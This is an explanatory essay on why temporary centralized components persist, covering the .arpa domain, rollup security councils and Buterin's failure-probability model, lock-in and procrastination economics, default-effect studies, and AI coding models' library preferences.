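# Temporary centralized defaults that become permanent, in blockchains, internet protocols and AI

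## What a temporary trusted component is, and how to tell when it has become permanent

Builders of networks and software often start with a central component that every user has to trust, and announce that something less central will replace it later. They remove some of these components on schedule, but others are still running decades later. The practice is old in internet engineering and common in blockchains, and AI companies and governments now describe some of their safety measures as provisional too. There is evidence in several fields on how often the replacement arrives and what determines whether it does, but researchers in those fields rarely read one another's work.

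### The .arpa domain

One unusually well-documented stopgap is .arpa, a name ending like .com or .org. In the early 1980s, the computers ("hosts") on the ARPANET, the US military research network from which the internet grew, had one-word names such as USC-ISIF. Hosts looked each other up in a single table, which an office called the Network Information Center maintained and every host had to copy. In November 1983, Mockapetris's *Domain Names* specified the domain name system, which would spread this work out by dividing names into parts and having whoever was responsible for each part keep its records. *The Domain Names Plan and Schedule*, from the same month, started all hosts in a single domain, so USC-ISIF became USC-ISIF.ARPA. The domain was named after the defence research agency that paid for the network.

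In *Domain Name System Implementation Schedule*, Postel (1984) called the ARPA domain "a temporary situation". Postel and Reynolds (1984), in *Domain Requirements*, labeled it TEMPORARY and wrote that it would "go out of business as soon as possible". Its hosts were to choose new domains, mostly within EDU, GOV, COM, MIL and ORG.

The ARPA domain was an *interim component*, a part of a system that its makers promised in writing to replace or remove later. Its *operator*, the party that runs the component and would have to give it up, was the defence agency (by then DARPA), with the Network Information Center as its agent. The new domains were the *successor*, the arrangement meant to take over. The *exit condition* is the stated event, test or date at which the component is to end. Here it was the departure of the last host, for which Postel and Reynolds set no date.

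The hosts did leave .arpa, but slowly. *Phase II of the MILNET Domain Name Implementation* (DDN Network Information Center, 1988) barred new hosts from registering there and set a deadline of 1 June 1990 for removing the old names. None remained by April 2000, when a US Department of Commerce letter described .arpa as holding a single record, in-addr.arpa. *Management Guidelines & Operational Requirements for the Address and Routing Parameter Area* (Huston, 2001) reproduces the letter in full.

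That record is the reason .arpa still exists. It serves reverse lookup, which means finding the name that belongs to a numerical address. To look up 128.9.160.55, a program reverses the order of the numbers and asks for 55.160.9.128.in-addr.arpa. In the 1983 design, this service had its own top-level domain, IN-ADDR, outside ARPA. Mockapetris (1986), in *Domain System Changes and Observations*, reported that IN-ADDR had become IN-ADDR.ARPA because many people thought a top-level name inappropriate for information about one particular network. The engineers had therefore given .arpa a second use, for the sake of tidier naming, within about fifteen months of the announcement that it would close.

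In 1998 a member of a network operators' mailing list proposed moving more of the internet's infrastructure records into .arpa. Sprunk (1998) objected that the records had no place there, quoting a guide from the 1980s that called the domain temporary, but the objection failed. DARPA formally dissociated itself from the domain in April 2000, and that year the name came to stand for "Address and Routing Parameter Area". Huston (2001) set rules for running .arpa as critical infrastructure under the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that oversees the design of internet standards. At that time .arpa had three subdomains. *ARPA Zone Management*, the register kept by IANA, which administers the domain, now lists seventeen, one of them deprecated. The IETF's *The eap.arpa. Domain and Extensible Authentication Protocol (EAP) Provisioning* (2026) added the newest in May 2026.

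Keeping the domain was probably the right decision. Huston's technical reason for placing it at the top level was that a name deeper in the tree would need more lookups, across servers in several domains, and each extra lookup can fail. The domain also no longer depended on DARPA, the operator that was supposed to give it up, because DARPA had done so.

Huston's account of the history is less satisfactory. It describes .arpa as a home for reverse lookup from the initial deployment of the system, which is hard to reconcile with the 1983 specification unless "initial deployment" extends to 1986. This is a small slip in a careful document, but such slips are worth watching for because people who maintain a stopgap that has become permanent tend to remember its permanent use as part of the plan.

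### Why builders begin with a central part

A *protocol* is a shared set of rules for exchanging messages that lets machines with different owners work together. A change to the rules takes effect only as fast as the owners install it. A central component avoids this delay because one office can make a change and everyone else receives it. The Network Information Center, for example, could rename every host by editing a table. It made .ARPA the *default*, meaning what users or developers get if they make no choice, so any host that had not joined another domain had .ARPA on its name. According to the guide that Sprunk quoted, the renaming was also meant to get host managers used to the new style of name and make them adapt their software.

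Postel's schedule, which reviews the previous timetable item by item, shows how uneven the work was. The two steps that put hosts into ARPA, a new version of the table and the switch to the new names, had happened on time. The first servers for the new system were up to five months late. The other domains had not opened, and Postel reported that little had been done to change the programs people used. The date after which the Center could stop keeping a complete table for research hosts slipped from September 1984 to September 1985. Military sites had no deadline for giving up the table. In November 1988 the Center was still sending out a table of more than 6,000 hosts and warning that it would eventually become impossible to maintain on time. A single office could finish the stopgap, but the successor needed work from hundreds of sites.

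Starting centrally can be faster, and it is safer while the code is untested. If new software has a fault, an operator with full control can stop it, correct the records and start again, which is not possible in a system that nobody controls. There may also be nobody to share the work with yet. The Center ran all the names under .MIL until the organizations concerned were ready to manage their own, which made sense when most of them had neither the servers nor the staff.

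In return, the builders accept a *trusted party*, a person or organization whose honesty and continued operation the system depends on. If the Center had entered a wrong address, or closed, every host that relied on the table would have suffered. Dricot and Pereira (2018), in *SoK*, call a system "softly uncentralisable" if its users can stop trusting any authority at any time without affecting the system. Such a system can become central for a while without harm, because the authority keeps its position only as long as everyone is content with it. For example, if the maintainers of an open-source project misbehave, anyone can copy the code and carry on, losing little except the name. Few central components meet this condition. Hosts in 1984 could not simply stop using the Center's table, so they had to rely on a promise that the arrangement would end.

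### Blockchains and rollups

A *blockchain* is a ledger that many computers keep copies of. The computers follow a protocol to agree on which entries come next, so that no single one can rewrite old entries or shut out new ones. People who build blockchains generally want to do without trusted parties, so any they install "for now" are easy to notice and often well documented. Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, can also store and run programs that hold money.

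Ethereum is slow and its space is expensive because thousands of computers repeat each step. A *rollup* is a network that processes transactions outside Ethereum and records the results on it. The *sequencer* is the machine or group that orders those transactions. The *proof system* is the code that shows the rollup's results are correct, so that nobody has to trust the sequencer's report of them. Most rollups also have a *security council*, a small group whose joint signatures can override that code, because the code is new and a bug in it could cost users their deposits.

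Ethereum developers grade rollups by how far people can still override their code. At stage 0, the people who run the rollup can overrule its code, so users must trust them. At stage 1, a working proof system settles the results, though a security council can still step in. At stage 2, the code determines the results, and the council may act only on errors that can be demonstrated on the blockchain. People who discuss these grades openly describe the early stages as temporary. In the forum thread *Proposed milestones for rollups taking off training wheels*, one participant favoured labelling stage 0 "under construction" so that users would understand how few guarantees it carries.

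### Which cases count, and five ways they end

Many systems are centralized because their owners prefer it or because users drifted towards one supplier. Dricot and Pereira describe an example involving XMPP, a chat protocol that lets users of different servers talk to each other. Google Talk became its largest participant, and in 2013 Google left the federation, so people on other servers had to open Google accounts to reach their Google contacts. This was a serious loss of decentralization, but nobody had introduced Google Talk as a stopgap, so the case doesn't show whether people keep promises to replace stopgaps.

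A case therefore counts only if the makers or the operator wrote down the temporary intent before the outcome was known. Later recollections do not count, for the reason Huston's history illustrates. A wish for an arrangement to end is also weaker than a commitment to end it. Postel and Reynolds wrote that it was "certainly not desired" for the Center to administer all the top-level domains forever. Unlike in their statement about ARPA, they named no successor and no event that would end the arrangement.

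Cases that qualify can end in five ways:

- Removed on schedule. The operator ends the component by the date, or at the event, that its makers named, and the successor takes over.
- Removed late. The successor takes over, but after the date.
- Replaced in name. Something changes, yet the same operator stays in control or another interim component fills the gap.
- Redefined as permanent. Those responsible withdraw the promise and keep the component, as they did with .arpa in 2000.
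- Dropped with no successor. The component ends and nothing takes over its job, either because the need has gone or because the operator has given up.

None of these is good or bad in itself. For example, a late removal may have protected users from a replacement that was still untested on the planned date.

Replacement in name is the hardest to recognize because it can look like success from outside. Suppose a company runs a rollup's sequencer on one machine, then spreads the job over ten of its own machines in ten cities. The service will survive a power cut better, but the company still decides the order of every transaction. *Defining Decentralization* (Szeląg, Abadi and Naseri, 2026) argues that writers on computing constantly confuse spreading out machines with spreading out control, and that the field has no generally accepted definition of decentralization. It proposes that any claim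 of decentralization should state its anchor, such as ownership or authority, since a system can run on many machines and still have a single centre of control. Its main example is federated learning, which trains an AI model on many people's devices without collecting their data. Researchers often call this decentralized, although in its basic form every device reports to one central server. For an interim component, the relevant anchor is authority, meaning who could change or stop the component before and who can now.

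One component may also need two entries. For example, the .arpa domain became permanent, although the interim arrangement of keeping host names in it ended.

Many temporary components are still running, but nobody has withdrawn the promise to remove them, and their age alone does not make them permanent. Huston reported in 2001 that work was under way to move .arpa off the root servers, the machines at the top of the naming system. Twenty years later, Davies and Arkko's *Nameservers for the Address and Routing Parameter Area ("arpa") Domain* was still setting out how to separate the two. For open cases like this, the useful facts are the component's age, whether its end date has passed and whether anyone has set a new one.

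*IAB Considerations for UNilateral Self-Address Fixing (UNSAF) Across Network Address Translation* (Daigle, 2002) offers two tests that can give an earlier sign. It deals with a problem created by home routers, which let several machines share one public address. A machine behind such a router does not know the address that outsiders see, so programmers had begun to have it ask a server elsewhere. The Internet Architecture Board would tolerate such workarounds only as short-term fixes, and wanted each proposal to define a narrow problem and describe an exit. The first test is whether people extend the fix to other problems, because they then depend on it for longer and it is "no longer accurate to call it 'short term'". The second is whether its use naturally declines as the proper technology spreads, as it does with the better fixes. A companion memo from the Network Working Group similarly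 asked protocol designers in general to identify the long-term costs and exit strategy of any short-term solution.

By the first test, .arpa had stopped being temporary by January 1986, when reverse lookup moved into it. No one in authority acknowledged this until about fourteen years later. The second test would have misled an observer who counted only the host names under .arpa, because those were declining as planned.

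### The stopgaps nobody remembers

Network engineers know the .arpa domain well because it survived. Postel's timetable also covers DHOSTS.TXT, a separate edition of the host table that carried the new-style names while the old table remained the standard. It appeared in November 1983 and became the standard table on schedule in March 1984, when the separate edition ceased to exist. The stopgap fully served its purpose, and hardly anyone has had reason to mention it since.

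A list of stopgaps compiled from memory can greatly overstate how many survive, because writers may remember survivors more often than removed ones. Let p be the true share of stopgaps that survive, a the chance that writers remember a survivor, and b the chance that they remember a removed one. The share of survivors in the list is then pa / (pa + (1 − p)b). Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 50 of 1,000 stopgaps survive, and that writers remember half of the survivors but only one in a hundred of the rest. The list will hold 25 survivors and nine or ten removed stopgaps, so survivors make up about 72% of it, when the true rate is 5%.

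More famous examples do not help estimate how often stopgaps become permanent, because they are selected in the same way. Individual histories can still show how a stopgap became permanent. To estimate the frequency, one has to start with a list compiled without regard to the outcome, such as every comment in a codebase that marks code as temporary, or every rollup on a public register, and then find out what became of each entry.

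## Models of why stopgaps persist and when keeping them is right

Economists have two well-known models of persistence that may help explain why stopgaps survive. One is about the users of a technology, and the other is about a person who keeps putting off a task. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, has proposed a model of when a rollup should give up its security council, and in that model keeping the stopgap is sometimes right. The economists were writing about typewriters, cars and unfinished papers, so applying their work to interim software components is an extrapolation, but a useful one because the models imply different remedies.

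### Lock-in among users

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled a market in which users choose between two technologies, A and B. Here A stands for an interim component and B for its successor. Users arrive one at a time in random order, and each makes one lasting choice. Type R users prefer A and type S users prefer B, but both types value a technology more when more people have already adopted it.

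An S user gets a + s·nA from choosing A and b + s·nB from choosing B. Here nA and nB are the numbers of earlier adopters, s is what each earlier adopter is worth to the user, and b is larger than a. The user therefore chooses A, despite preferring B, once

nA − nB > (b − a)/s.

After that point both types choose A, so its lead can only grow, which is called *lock-in*. If S users value their preference for B at 10 and each earlier adopter at 0.5, they are indifferent when A leads by 10/0.5 = 20, so A locks in when its lead reaches 21.

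Until then, each arrival moves the lead up or down by one, like a running tally of coin tosses. If the two types are equally common and their preferences equally strong, A and B start with even chances of winning. A head start of ten users raises A's chance to 31/42, or about 74%. Interim components usually have a head start because they exist first.

Arthur had described a case even closer to a stopgap in an earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). People adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time, and by the time those conditions change, users and the surrounding equipment have adapted to it. Arthur thought this was the most common situation in practice, and represented it as a run of R users followed only by S users. With the numbers above, if 21 R users arrive before the successor is ready, every later user will choose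 the interim component, even though all of them prefer the successor. If only 19 arrive, the first S user and everyone afterwards will choose the successor, so a short delay in finishing it can permanently decide the outcome.

Reversing the outcome also becomes more expensive over time. A payment of slightly more than 0.5 would persuade an S user to choose B when A's lead is 21, but it would take more than 40 when the lead is 100. Arthur concluded that small subsidies to an excluded technology achieve nothing, while a large enough subsidy can shift the whole market to it.

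Arthur kept the model simple by assuming that users never switch, that they ignore what later users will do, and that nobody owns or prices either technology. The first assumption is often false for software. For example, hosts that had already adopted .arpa left it because the people who ran the network set a deadline. The lock-in Arthur described should be strongest where nobody can set such a deadline.

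### The dispute over whether harmful lock-in happens

The standard example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. In the account given in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985), Christopher Sholes arranged the keys by trial and error, partly to stop the bars of an early typewriter from jamming. As late as 1880 there were probably no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rival designs that could not jam were coming onto the market. Touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, and teachers taught it on QWERTY. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout. By about 1905 the main rival manufacturers were offering QWERTY too, even though the mechanical reason for it was disappearing.

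David named three conditions that produced this result. First, the parts of the system had to fit each other, in this case the keyboard and the typist's memory. Second, the system became cheaper for each user as more people used it. Third, the investment was hard to reverse, because typists could not easily relearn the keys even though a manufacturer could rearrange them cheaply. All three conditions are common in networked software, where programs written for one service often need changes before they will work with another.

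David also argued that the industry had settled on the wrong keyboard. The evidence came from US Navy experiments, which reportedly showed that retraining a typist on the layout August Dvorak patented in the 1930s paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior. Their *Typing Errors* (1996), published in Reason, gave a fuller account of the Navy study. Fourteen typists who retrained on Dvorak keyboards went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%, while eighteen who took further training on QWERTY gained 28%. But the experimenters measured the Dvorak group's gain from the first test to the last, and the QWERTY group's from the average of the first four tests to the average of the last four. Averaging the first four tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. According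 to an expert who later tested keyboards for the US government, Dvorak, who owned the patent, ran the Navy experiment himself.

This criticism seriously undermines the Navy study but leaves much of David's history intact. In *Path Dependence*, a survey of the debate, Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed the claim that independent typing teachers tipped the market toward QWERTY. Estimates of Dvorak's advantage now range from 2% to about 10%, and Puffert accepts that switching would cost more than it gained. QWERTY is therefore a reasonably good example of history deciding an outcome, but it doesn't make a strong case that people get stuck with bad ones.

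Liebowitz and Margolis also raised a more general objection. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* distinguishes harmless dependence on the past, choices that people later regret for reasons they could not have foreseen, and errors that somebody could have corrected at a profit. Liebowitz and Margolis accepted that the first two are everywhere, but doubted that anyone had found a real case of the third.

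In one of Arthur's examples, all users are alike. Technology A gives its first adopter a payoff of 10, which rises by 1 for every ten adoptions. Technology B starts at 4 and rises by 3 for every ten. Users who look only at today's payoff all choose A, although B would give a higher payoff once more than thirty people had adopted it. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that anyone who knows this can profit from it. The owner of B can pay early users to join and recover the cost from later ones, so the error should correct itself.

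One reply is that someone who knows of a better arrangement can profit by getting others to adopt it. For stopgaps, the first half of this reply is unusually strong and the second unusually weak. The makers of an interim component have already announced a successor, so somebody knows of a better arrangement, or at least believes in it. But the successor is often an open standard or a shared protocol that nobody owns, so nobody can recover the cost of paying people to adopt it, while the interim component usually has an owner. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) limited their negative finding to private markets and added, "In nonmarket contexts less is known."

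Puffert's best case of costly persistence is the small coal wagon on British railways, which the economist Thorstein Veblen mocked in 1915. One historian has estimated that larger, modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56% and given society a return of about 24% a year on the investment. Another has defended the small wagons as convenient for small deliveries, though there is evidence that few coal users benefited from such deliveries. Mines and other private owners held many of the wagons, and regulations required the railways to carry them or pay compensation. The railways would also have saved little until a large share of the wagons had been replaced. The small wagons remained in use until the government nationalized both the railways and the mines after the Second World War, and were then quickly replaced.

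Nobody had introduced the wagons as a stopgap, but the case shows why one can persist. The change would have benefited a party that did not control the component, and those who did control it had no reason to give it up. Railways did much better where they could coordinate. North America had six track gauges in wide use by the 1870s, then moved to a continental standard soon after demand for long-distance traffic grew. Lock-in is best thought of as a switching cost that varies in size and that people sometimes pay.

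### Putting off the removal

In Arthur's model, the number of users is the obstacle to removing a stopgap. But an operator may also fail to remove a component that nobody else is defending, simply because removing it is unpleasant work. Akerlof's *Procrastination and Obedience* (1991) showed how a series of small, almost sensible decisions can add up to a large loss. O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later* (1999) turned the idea into a general model.

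In a simple version for stopgaps, removal costs the operator C, which it pays at once. Every period of delay does harm worth h, which arrives in the following period. The operator has a *present bias*: it multiplies all future costs by β, a number below 1, but treats all future periods alike. If it removes the component now, the cost is C. If it waits one period and removes the component then, the cost as it looks today is β(C + h). Waiting looks better whenever β(C + h) < C, which rearranges to

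h < C(1 − β)/β.

Let C = 100 and β = 0.8, so the threshold is 25, and let h = 20. Removing the component today costs 100. Waiting until the next period appears to cost 0.8 × (100 + 20) = 96, so the operator waits. The figures are the same in the next period, so it waits again. After five periods, the delay has cost 100, as much as removal would have, and the component is still in place.

The operator keeps waiting only because it wrongly believes that it will act next time. O'Donoghue and Rabin call people with this belief naive, and those who foresee their own behaviour sophisticated. With the same numbers, a sophisticated operator will accept one period's delay, at an apparent cost of 96, but not two, because the apparent cost would then be 0.8 × 140 = 112, more than the 100 it costs to act now. It therefore acts now if it knows that it would not act next time, and loses at most one period's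 harm, or 20. This fits O'Donoghue and Rabin's general finding that when the cost of acting is immediate, a small present bias can do severe damage only to the naive.

An operator can delay indefinitely even if it only slightly underestimates its own present bias. In *Choice and Procrastination* (2000), O'Donoghue and Rabin studied people who know that they have a present bias but underestimate it. Suppose the operator's true β is 0.8, but it believes its β will be 0.84 from now on. At 0.84 the threshold is about 19, which is below the harm of 20, so the operator expects to remove the component next period and waits. The same reasoning repeats every period, so the operator can be sincere each time it announces that removal will happen "next quarter".

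The same paper shows that adding a better option can cause a person to do nothing, a result that also applies to software roadmaps. People choose which task to plan by its long-run benefit, but whether they start today depends on its immediate cost. Suppose that a modest successor would cost 60 and prevent harm of 20 per period. The threshold for that cost is 15, so the operator would build it immediately. Then engineers propose an ideal successor that costs 100 and prevents harm of 24 per period. If the system will run for many years, the ideal version is the better plan, so the operator drops the modest one. But the threshold for a cost of 100 is 25, so the operator keeps putting off the ideal version too, and the interim component stays in place. A builder who wants a stopgap to end may therefore do better to promise a smaller improvement.

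These models describe individuals, and neither paper tests them on companies or standards bodies. Organizations could behave similarly if managers are responsible for this year's budget and someone else for next year's, but that is an assumption. Delay can also be sensible. Even an operator with no present bias should wait if the cost of removal is falling by more than h per period, for instance because engineers are finishing the successor. In practice, this means checking whether anyone is working on the successor.

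### Operators who gain from the component, and operators who pay for it

So far the operator has suffered all the harm of delay. More often it suffers only part of it, and some operators are paid for running the component. If the operator bears a share k of the harm and earns g per period, it will wait whenever

kh − g < C(1 − β)/β.

Suppose the harm is still 20 per period, and the operator bears 2 of it and earns 5 from keeping the component. The operator gains 3 from every period of delay, so it will never remove the component voluntarily, even if it has no present bias and removal is free. Reminders and self-imposed deadlines, which may help a procrastinator, won't change its decision. Somebody has to reduce what the operator earns from the component or increase its share of the harm.

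In the discussion under Buterin's *A simple L2 security and finalization roadmap*, one participant made this argument about Base, a rollup run by the exchange Coinbase. The participant wrote that Base would not decentralize because it keeps all the fees and because a decentralized version would be too slow. This is a forecast based on incentives, not evidence of what Coinbase will do, but it is worth asking whether any operator has similar reasons to stay centralized.

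Outsiders can also make waiting more harmful to the operator. L2BEAT, which grades rollups, tightened its requirements for stage 1 in *Stages update* and gave the affected projects six months to meet them or lose their grade. This adds to the harm that the operator itself feels, but only if its users care about the grade.

The incentives reverse when the component burdens its operator, as a safety check that slows down a product may. Removing it helps the operator immediately, while any harm comes later and may fall on other people. O'Donoghue and Rabin found that people with a present bias take such immediate benefits too early, and that foresight makes them act even earlier. A person who knows they will give in near the end sees less point in holding out until then, so they give in sooner, and the same reasoning then applies to the period before that. An operator that expects to drop a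 burdensome safeguard eventually may therefore drop it well before its planned end, without having intended to break a promise.

### When a rollup should remove its security council

All of these models assume that the successor works. For a rollup, this is the main uncertainty, because the proof system that would replace the council may have bugs. The council can also fail. In *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, Buterin (2025) set out a way to compare the two risks.

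Buterin assumes that each council member independently has a 10% chance of being "broken", meaning that the member signs things they should not and fails to sign things they should. He also assumes that the proof system fails with probability p. The chance that the rollup fails then depends on its stage.

At stage 0 the council has seven members and any four can overrule the proof system, so the rollup fails if at least four are broken, however good the proof system is. If each member independently has a 10% chance of being broken, the probability of failure is the sum, for i from 4 to 7, of (7 choose i) × 0.1^i × 0.9^(7−i), which is 0.2728%.

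At stage 1 there are eight members, and six must agree to overrule the proof system. The rollup can fail in two ways. Six or more members may be broken and force through a false result, which has a probability of 0.0000234. Or the proof system may fail, with probability p, while three or more members are broken, leaving too few to correct it. The probability of at least three broken members is 0.0381, so the total probability of failure is 0.0381p + 0.0000234.

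At stage 2, in this simplified version, the council has no role and the rollup fails whenever the proof system does, with probability p.

| Chance that the proof system fails (p) | Failure at stage 0 | Failure at stage 1 | Failure at stage 2 | Safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.27% | 0.38% | 10% | Stage 0 |
| 1% | 0.27% | 0.040% | 1% | Stage 1 |
| 0.01% | 0.27% | 0.0027% | 0.01% | Stage 1 |
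| 0.001% | 0.27% | 0.0024% | 0.001% | Stage 2 |

Stage 0 and stage 1 are equally safe when 0.0381p + 0.0000234 = 0.002728, so p is about 7.1%. Stage 1 and stage 2 are equally safe when 0.0381p + 0.0000234 = p, so p is about 0.0024%, or one in 41,000. Stage 1 is safest between those values, so on these assumptions it is right to keep a council with limited powers for almost any proof system that is good but not extremely reliable.

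Proof systems are not yet extremely reliable. According to L2BEAT, bugs led the operators of OP Mainnet, a large rollup, to fall back on trusted parties in August 2024. A failure rate as low as one in 41,000 would also be almost impossible to confirm by observation, because 95% confidence would require about 123,000 independent trials without a failure.

The weakest assumption is that council members fail independently. Buterin says so, and mentions that they could collude, or that the same people could coerce or hack all of them. The effect of this is larger than it may seem. Suppose there is a 1% chance that all the members fail together, and that they otherwise fail independently as before. (This is a calculation made here, not one of Buterin's.) The failure rates become:

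- Stage 0: 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.002728, or about 1.27%.
- Stage 1: 0.01 + 0.99 × (0.0381p + 0.0000234).
- Stage 2: p, as before.

The boundary between stages 1 and 2 moves from 0.0024% to about 1.04%, more than four hundred times higher. The boundary between stages 0 and 1 stays at 7.1%, because a joint failure would break both equally. If the chance of joint failure is above about 6.8%, stage 1 is never the safest choice. A rollup with a council cannot be safer than the council, so the chance of joint failure roughly determines how good the proof system has to be before the council should be removed.

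Buterin's roadmap proposes a proof system that combines three different kinds of checking and accepts a result once two agree. If each kind fails 1% of the time and their failures are independent, at least two will fail together about 0.03% of the time. This system is still too weak for stage 2 with Buterin's original council, but easily good enough if the council's members have a 1% chance of failing together. Two engineers could therefore agree completely about the code but disagree about removing the council because they have different opinions of its members.

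Buterin concludes that stage 0 is "pretty much never justified", partly because council members' failures are linked. The calculation above supports that reason if the failure is confined to the company that runs the rollup, but not if the whole council fails at once. The rules for stage 1 require at least three of the eight members to come from outside the company, so the company has at most five members and cannot reach the required six signatures alone. On a stage 0 council where the company holds four of the seven seats, its members could approve any action without outside support.

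A common practical objection to stage 1 is that six people may be too slow to sign in an emergency. Buterin's answer is to let any single member delay withdrawals for a week or two while the others respond. A higher threshold also makes it easier for an attacker to stop the council from preventing harm, even as it makes it harder for the council to do harm itself. L2BEAT describes a council that needs ten of its thirteen members to act, so an attacker could block it by bribing four, or only one if all thirteen had to sign.

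The model also leaves out time. It gives no period for the 10%, which could apply to a month or to ten years, and it treats p as fixed, although engineers can reduce it by testing and review. Buterin warns against moving to stage 2 too soon if doing so takes effort away from improving the proof system. An exit condition for a security council should therefore depend on the proof system's quality, such as the audits it has passed and how long it has run without serious faults. If the condition were only a calendar date, the council could be removed while the code is still a greater danger than the council.

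### Four predictions

Together the models give four predictions about real stopgaps, which histories and measurements can confirm or contradict:

1. Stopgaps last longer when they pay the operator. The comparison should be between components that are about equally hard to replace, since otherwise technical difficulty could explain the difference.
2. Stopgaps last longer when many other people or programs depend on them. The right number to use is how many depended on the component at its planned end, because anything that survives for decades will collect dependents along the way. Income also tends to grow with the number of users, so the most informative cases are those like .arpa, which a great many programs use but whose original operator was content to give it up.
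3. Stopgaps last longer when the successor is unproven. In that case they should go fairly soon after the successor has built up a good record. If one remains for years afterwards, its operator's caution is no longer a good explanation.
4. Stopgaps that cost the operator money or speed lapse early unless an outsider enforces them. A promise by the operator alone should make little difference once keeping it becomes expensive, whereas a law, a contract or a regulator with the power to impose a penalty should make a large one.

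## Experiments on defaults and the lifespan of stopgap code

Arthur's model and the procrastination model both explain persistence by the effort or expense of changing. Experimenters have also tested whether people keep an existing arrangement when changing it takes almost no effort or money. Software researchers have tracked thousands of temporary fixes through programs' histories to see how many disappeared, and their results are the closest we have to a base rate for how often stopgaps last.

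### Staying with what is in place

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students a questionnaire about imaginary decisions. In one decision, the student inherited money and chose among four investments. In other versions of that decision, much of the inheritance was already in one of the four, and moving it would cost next to nothing. Each student saw only one version, so the experimenters could compare how popular an investment was as a new option with how popular it was when much of the money was already in it.

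Let N be the share of people who choose an option when nothing is in place yet. Across all the decisions, Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that

share choosing it when it is in place = 0.17 + 0.83N,

share choosing it when something else is in place = 0.83N.

If two options would otherwise split people evenly, about 59% choose whichever is already in place. Unpopular options gain the most. An option that 10% would otherwise choose attracts about 25% when it is already in place, while one that 90% would choose rises only to about 92%. By this estimate, an interim component that few engineers would choose today can keep a fair amount of support just because it is already running.

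The students also valued the difference between the two buildings differently depending on which one their imaginary firm already occupied. When it was in the older building, they would pay on average about 10% of the newer building's rent to move to the newer one. When it was in the newer building, they wanted a discount of about 22% to move to the older one.

The results were weaker when the students had chosen the existing arrangement themselves. In this task, they ran an airline and leased aircraft for two consecutive years, with no charge for changing the fleet. In the clearest version, 62% of those who began with a bad forecast chose a large fleet, while 79% of those who got the same forecast after a good first year kept a large one. But only two of the four versions showed a statistically significant effect, and one showed a slight difference in the opposite direction.

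The participants were unpaid students answering hypothetical questions in class, but *Revisiting status quo bias* (Xiao, Lam and colleagues, 2021) replicated the main finding. It repeated four of the decisions with about 600 Americans recruited online and found the bias in all but one, the choice of a car's colour.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser also looked at real choices, including the health plans of Harvard's employees. The insurer Blue Cross had the dominant plan in 1980, but newer plans then became popular with new staff. In every age group, employees who had enrolled before 1980 were two to four times as likely as new ones to be in Blue Cross, and in most years fewer than 4% of employees switched. Some of them probably stayed for a good reason, such as keeping their doctor. But when Blue Cross introduced a cheaper version of its plan, 466 members moved to it in one year, about 5% of everyone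 enrolled. People who would not leave for an unfamiliar plan accepted a modified version of their own, which suggests that a successor may spread faster if it resembles the stopgap.

Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a US company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan unless they opted out. Participation rose substantially. Many of the new members also kept the company's default contribution rate and investment fund, although they could have changed both at any time. Few earlier employees had chosen that combination.

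*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies of defaults, covering 73,675 participants. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.83. If two options would otherwise be equally popular, an effect of this size means that roughly 63% of people choose an option when it is the default and 37% choose it when the other option is the default.

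The studies behind that average had very different results. White and colleagues (2021) stress in *The Limits of Defaults* that I² was 98%, so chance explains almost none of the variation between the studies. Several studies found no significant effect, and two found that people moved away from the default. Jachimowicz and colleagues found stronger effects where people saw the default as a recommendation or as the status quo. If that is right, prominently labeling a default "temporary" may make people less likely to keep it, because they would be less likely to see it as a recommendation.

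The average is also probably too high, since journals publish positive results more readily than null ones. In *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias*, Maier and colleagues (2022) reanalysed a broader collection of experiments that included reminders and labels as well as defaults. When they adjusted for this bias, the average effect almost vanished. Their result is a good reason not to rely on 0.68, though it does not directly correct the figure for defaults, which may well work better than reminders.

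### From individuals to organizations

In most of these experiments, one person makes one choice and can usually change it by ticking a different box. To replace a component, an organization needs engineers to build the successor, managers to fund it, and often outsiders to change their own software. The participants also earned nothing from the default, whereas the operator of an interim component may collect fees from it.

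Samuelson and Zeckhauser expected the bias to be stronger in real organizations. Groups pressure their members to follow existing policy, and people may not even notice that there is a decision to make, whereas the questionnaire always listed the alternatives. The argument is plausible, but neither the questionnaire nor the pension and health data tested it. Organizations also have auditors, competitors and new managers, who can force a review that an individual would never get around to.

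The experiments give some reason to think that a component gains support from being in place, even without lock-in or fees, but their numbers should not be applied to a standards body or a company.

### What AI coding models choose

Programmers increasingly let AI models choose the libraries and services for new software. If the models mostly choose what was common in their training data, they could carry old defaults into new programs without anyone deciding to keep them.

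In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 525 Python programming tasks without naming a library. All eight most often used NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib. The models used NumPy, a library for numerical work, in 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions did not use it. The prompt told them to use an external library, which could have encouraged this, but looser prompts produced similar preferences. When asked to start new projects in which speed was important, such as a trading platform, the models used Python in 58% of cases and never used Rust, a language designed for fast and memory-safe programs.

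These were older models, such as GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Results from later tests are more mixed. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, put 2,430 open-ended requests to Anthropic's coding agent, using three models and four sample projects. The agent chose GitHub Actions, a service that tests and releases code, in 152 of 162 identifiable picks for that job, and Stripe in 64 of 70 picks for payments. But it never made Redux, a long-established JavaScript library, its main choice. Ong and Vikati acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the agent picks a tool because it is good or because it is common in the training data.

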